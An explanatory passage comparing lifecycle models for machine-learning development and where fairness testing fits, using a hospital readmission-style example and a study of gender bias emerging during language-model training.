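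Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, also use three phases but give each of them four stages. Project planning and problem formulation come before any work with data. The stages after release include user training and "deprovisioning", or withdrawal from use. The researchers, from the University of York and the Alan Turing Institute, apply this scheme to a tool that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. They raise questions that can't be answered by comparing groups of patients: what happens to a clinician who disagrees with the tool, and whether it is fair to expect clinicians to monitor it on top of their other work.

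User training also matters to patients. If nurses knew that the hospital's model often misses people whose earlier admissions were at other hospitals, they could look for those patients themselves. Withdrawal matters because labels influenced by a model stay in the records after it is withdrawn.

In *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) divide machine-learning development for health care into six steps, with purpose and population before data. They point out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. For example, the US government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African". A hospital that adopted the new category could see the gap between two groups change simply because some patients had been reclassified into a third.

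These divisions are proposals. For evidence of what an organisation actually does, Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, interviewed 17 people at the bank ING and compared their accounts with three standard models of development, including Microsoft's nine stages. Two of the steps they found missing bear directly on fairness:

- **A feasibility study.** At the end of the first round of work, everyone with a stake in the project decides whether to continue. They consider whether it solves a business problem, complies with ethical and governance rules, and justifies its cost.
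- **A risk assessment.** A specialised team that did not build the model helps to check it against regulations, ethics and the bank's values.

Teams do the feasibility study after examining some data, and the interviewees said that requirements often become clear only then. This makes it hard to finish defining the problem before collecting data.

The interviews also revealed that a second team at ING sometimes rewrites a model in another programming language before release, so test results for the first version may not hold for the one customers encounter. The researchers saw no automated tests for fairness. These findings come from one bank several years ago, and one employee who read the paper noted that ING had no standard method for developing such systems.

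| Division | Deciding what to build | Checking before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shome and colleagues | One box in the diagram, which the text doesn't discuss | Evaluation, in the same phase as training | Monitoring and updates |
| Ashmore and colleagues | Requirements taken as given | Separate verification stage with its own data | Integration, monitoring and updates |
| Kaas and colleagues | Project planning and problem formulation | Testing and documentation | User training, monitoring, updates and withdrawal |
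| Were and colleagues | Purpose and population | Validation | Deployment |
| Haakman and colleagues, on ING | Problem statement, then a feasibility study | Risk assessment with a specialised team | Monitoring, but no withdrawal observed |

### The case for three phases

The Delft researchers probably knew what they were leaving out, since two of them, Cruz and van Deursen, had helped write the ING study. Three phases were enough for their 2024 diagram, which only had to show where an earlier fairness test would fit.

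LinkedIn had already arrived at a similar three-part scheme. *LiFT* (2020) describes a toolkit that compares the groups' sizes and labels before training, and the model's predictions and errors for each group afterwards. The third part is continuous measurement while the model is in use. The toolkit handles the first two parts through connection points that LinkedIn's machine-learning system already had, so engineers don't need a new process.

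A longer list of stages also takes more time to follow, especially if each stage requires a document. One IT manager at ING said that people spent 70% of their time writing documents explaining that their code complied with the rules. A small hospital team is more likely to follow three phases than twelve stages.

The three phases are therefore a good guide to when to measure, but they give little guidance on who must decide what. A hospital that used them as its project plan could go from data collection to release without anyone having to justify the label or get an outsider's approval. To fix this, the hospital could have the team write down, before collecting data, what the model will predict, for whom, and why it is better than the nurses' own judgement. Someone who didn't build the model would then review that document and the test results before release.

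### Language models trained by another company

The three phases fit less well if the hospital doesn't train the model itself. Suppose it pays for access to a large language model, gives the model each patient's discharge notes and asks whether the patient needs a visit. The model is pretrained, meaning its supplier has already trained it on a very large amount of text, mostly by having it predict the next word. The supplier may then have adjusted it using ratings of its answers by people or other models.

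Most of the data work therefore happened at another company, with no particular use in mind. In pretraining, the label is the next word. That word is neither a favourable nor an unfavourable outcome for a patient, so the hospital couldn't calculate a label gap even with access to all the text. Ratings are closer to ordinary labels, but a judgement that one answer is better than another usually isn't linked to a patient group.

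Ashmore and colleagues place the reuse of a trained model in the model learning phase, so problems in the supplier's data would enter the project after the hospital had finished checking its own data. A hospital could require an internal audit of a pretrained model before using it, as ING does for AI tools and libraries that its staff use on sensitive data.

Bias can also develop during training, as researchers at Apple found. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined versions of the Pythia language models from different points in training. The researchers gave the models sentences that mention two occupations and one pronoun, such as "The nurse phoned the carpenter and asked him to come early," and asked for the gender of both people. In this example, the right answers are "male" for the carpenter and "not specified" for the nurse.

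The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer, separately for "male" and "female" answers. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the two results began to diverge after about 80,000 training steps, as the model became better at answering "male" and more confident in that answer. Stopping training there would have reduced the difference from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. The large model was also more likely than one with 160 million parameters to assume a gender where the sentence gave none.

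Pythia is a family of research models, and the study covers only two genders and occupational stereotypes based on US statistics. Patel and colleagues add that stopping training early avoids the bias without removing its cause, and might worsen other biases. The result still matters for the three phases because the whole change took place within one of them, model training, and tests before and after that phase would not show when the bias appeared. Unless the supplier publishes the intermediate versions, only the supplier can test them and choose an earlier one.

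The hospital still has work in every phase, as the table shows.

| Phase | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data | Decides what the model should be able to do in general | Decides what to ask about each patient |
| Start-up | Collects text and ratings | Labels some of its own patients' records |
| Experimental | Trains the model and chooses a version to release | Compares instructions to the model, by group |
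| Production | Replaces or withdraws versions | Monitors results and repeats its tests on each new version |

The hospital's labelled records matter most. Any bias tests the supplier publishes can help the hospital choose between models, but a test on pronouns and occupations can't show how many patients in group B the model would miss. The supplier doesn't know the hospital's patients or what its staff write about them. If notes on group B are shorter, for example because those patients have less contact with doctors, a model that treats identical notes identically could still miss more of the group's patients in need.

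Changing the instructions can also change which patients the model selects, so the hospital should treat each wording as a separate candidate model. If the hospital trains the model further on its own labels, it can check those labels by group first, as with any other dataset.

The same language model might also summarise notes for nurses or answer patients' questions. A good result for selecting patients is weak evidence of how the model will perform in these uses, and each use needs its own definition of a harmful error. For summaries, the hospital could count how often the model leaves out an earlier admission and compare the rates between the groups.
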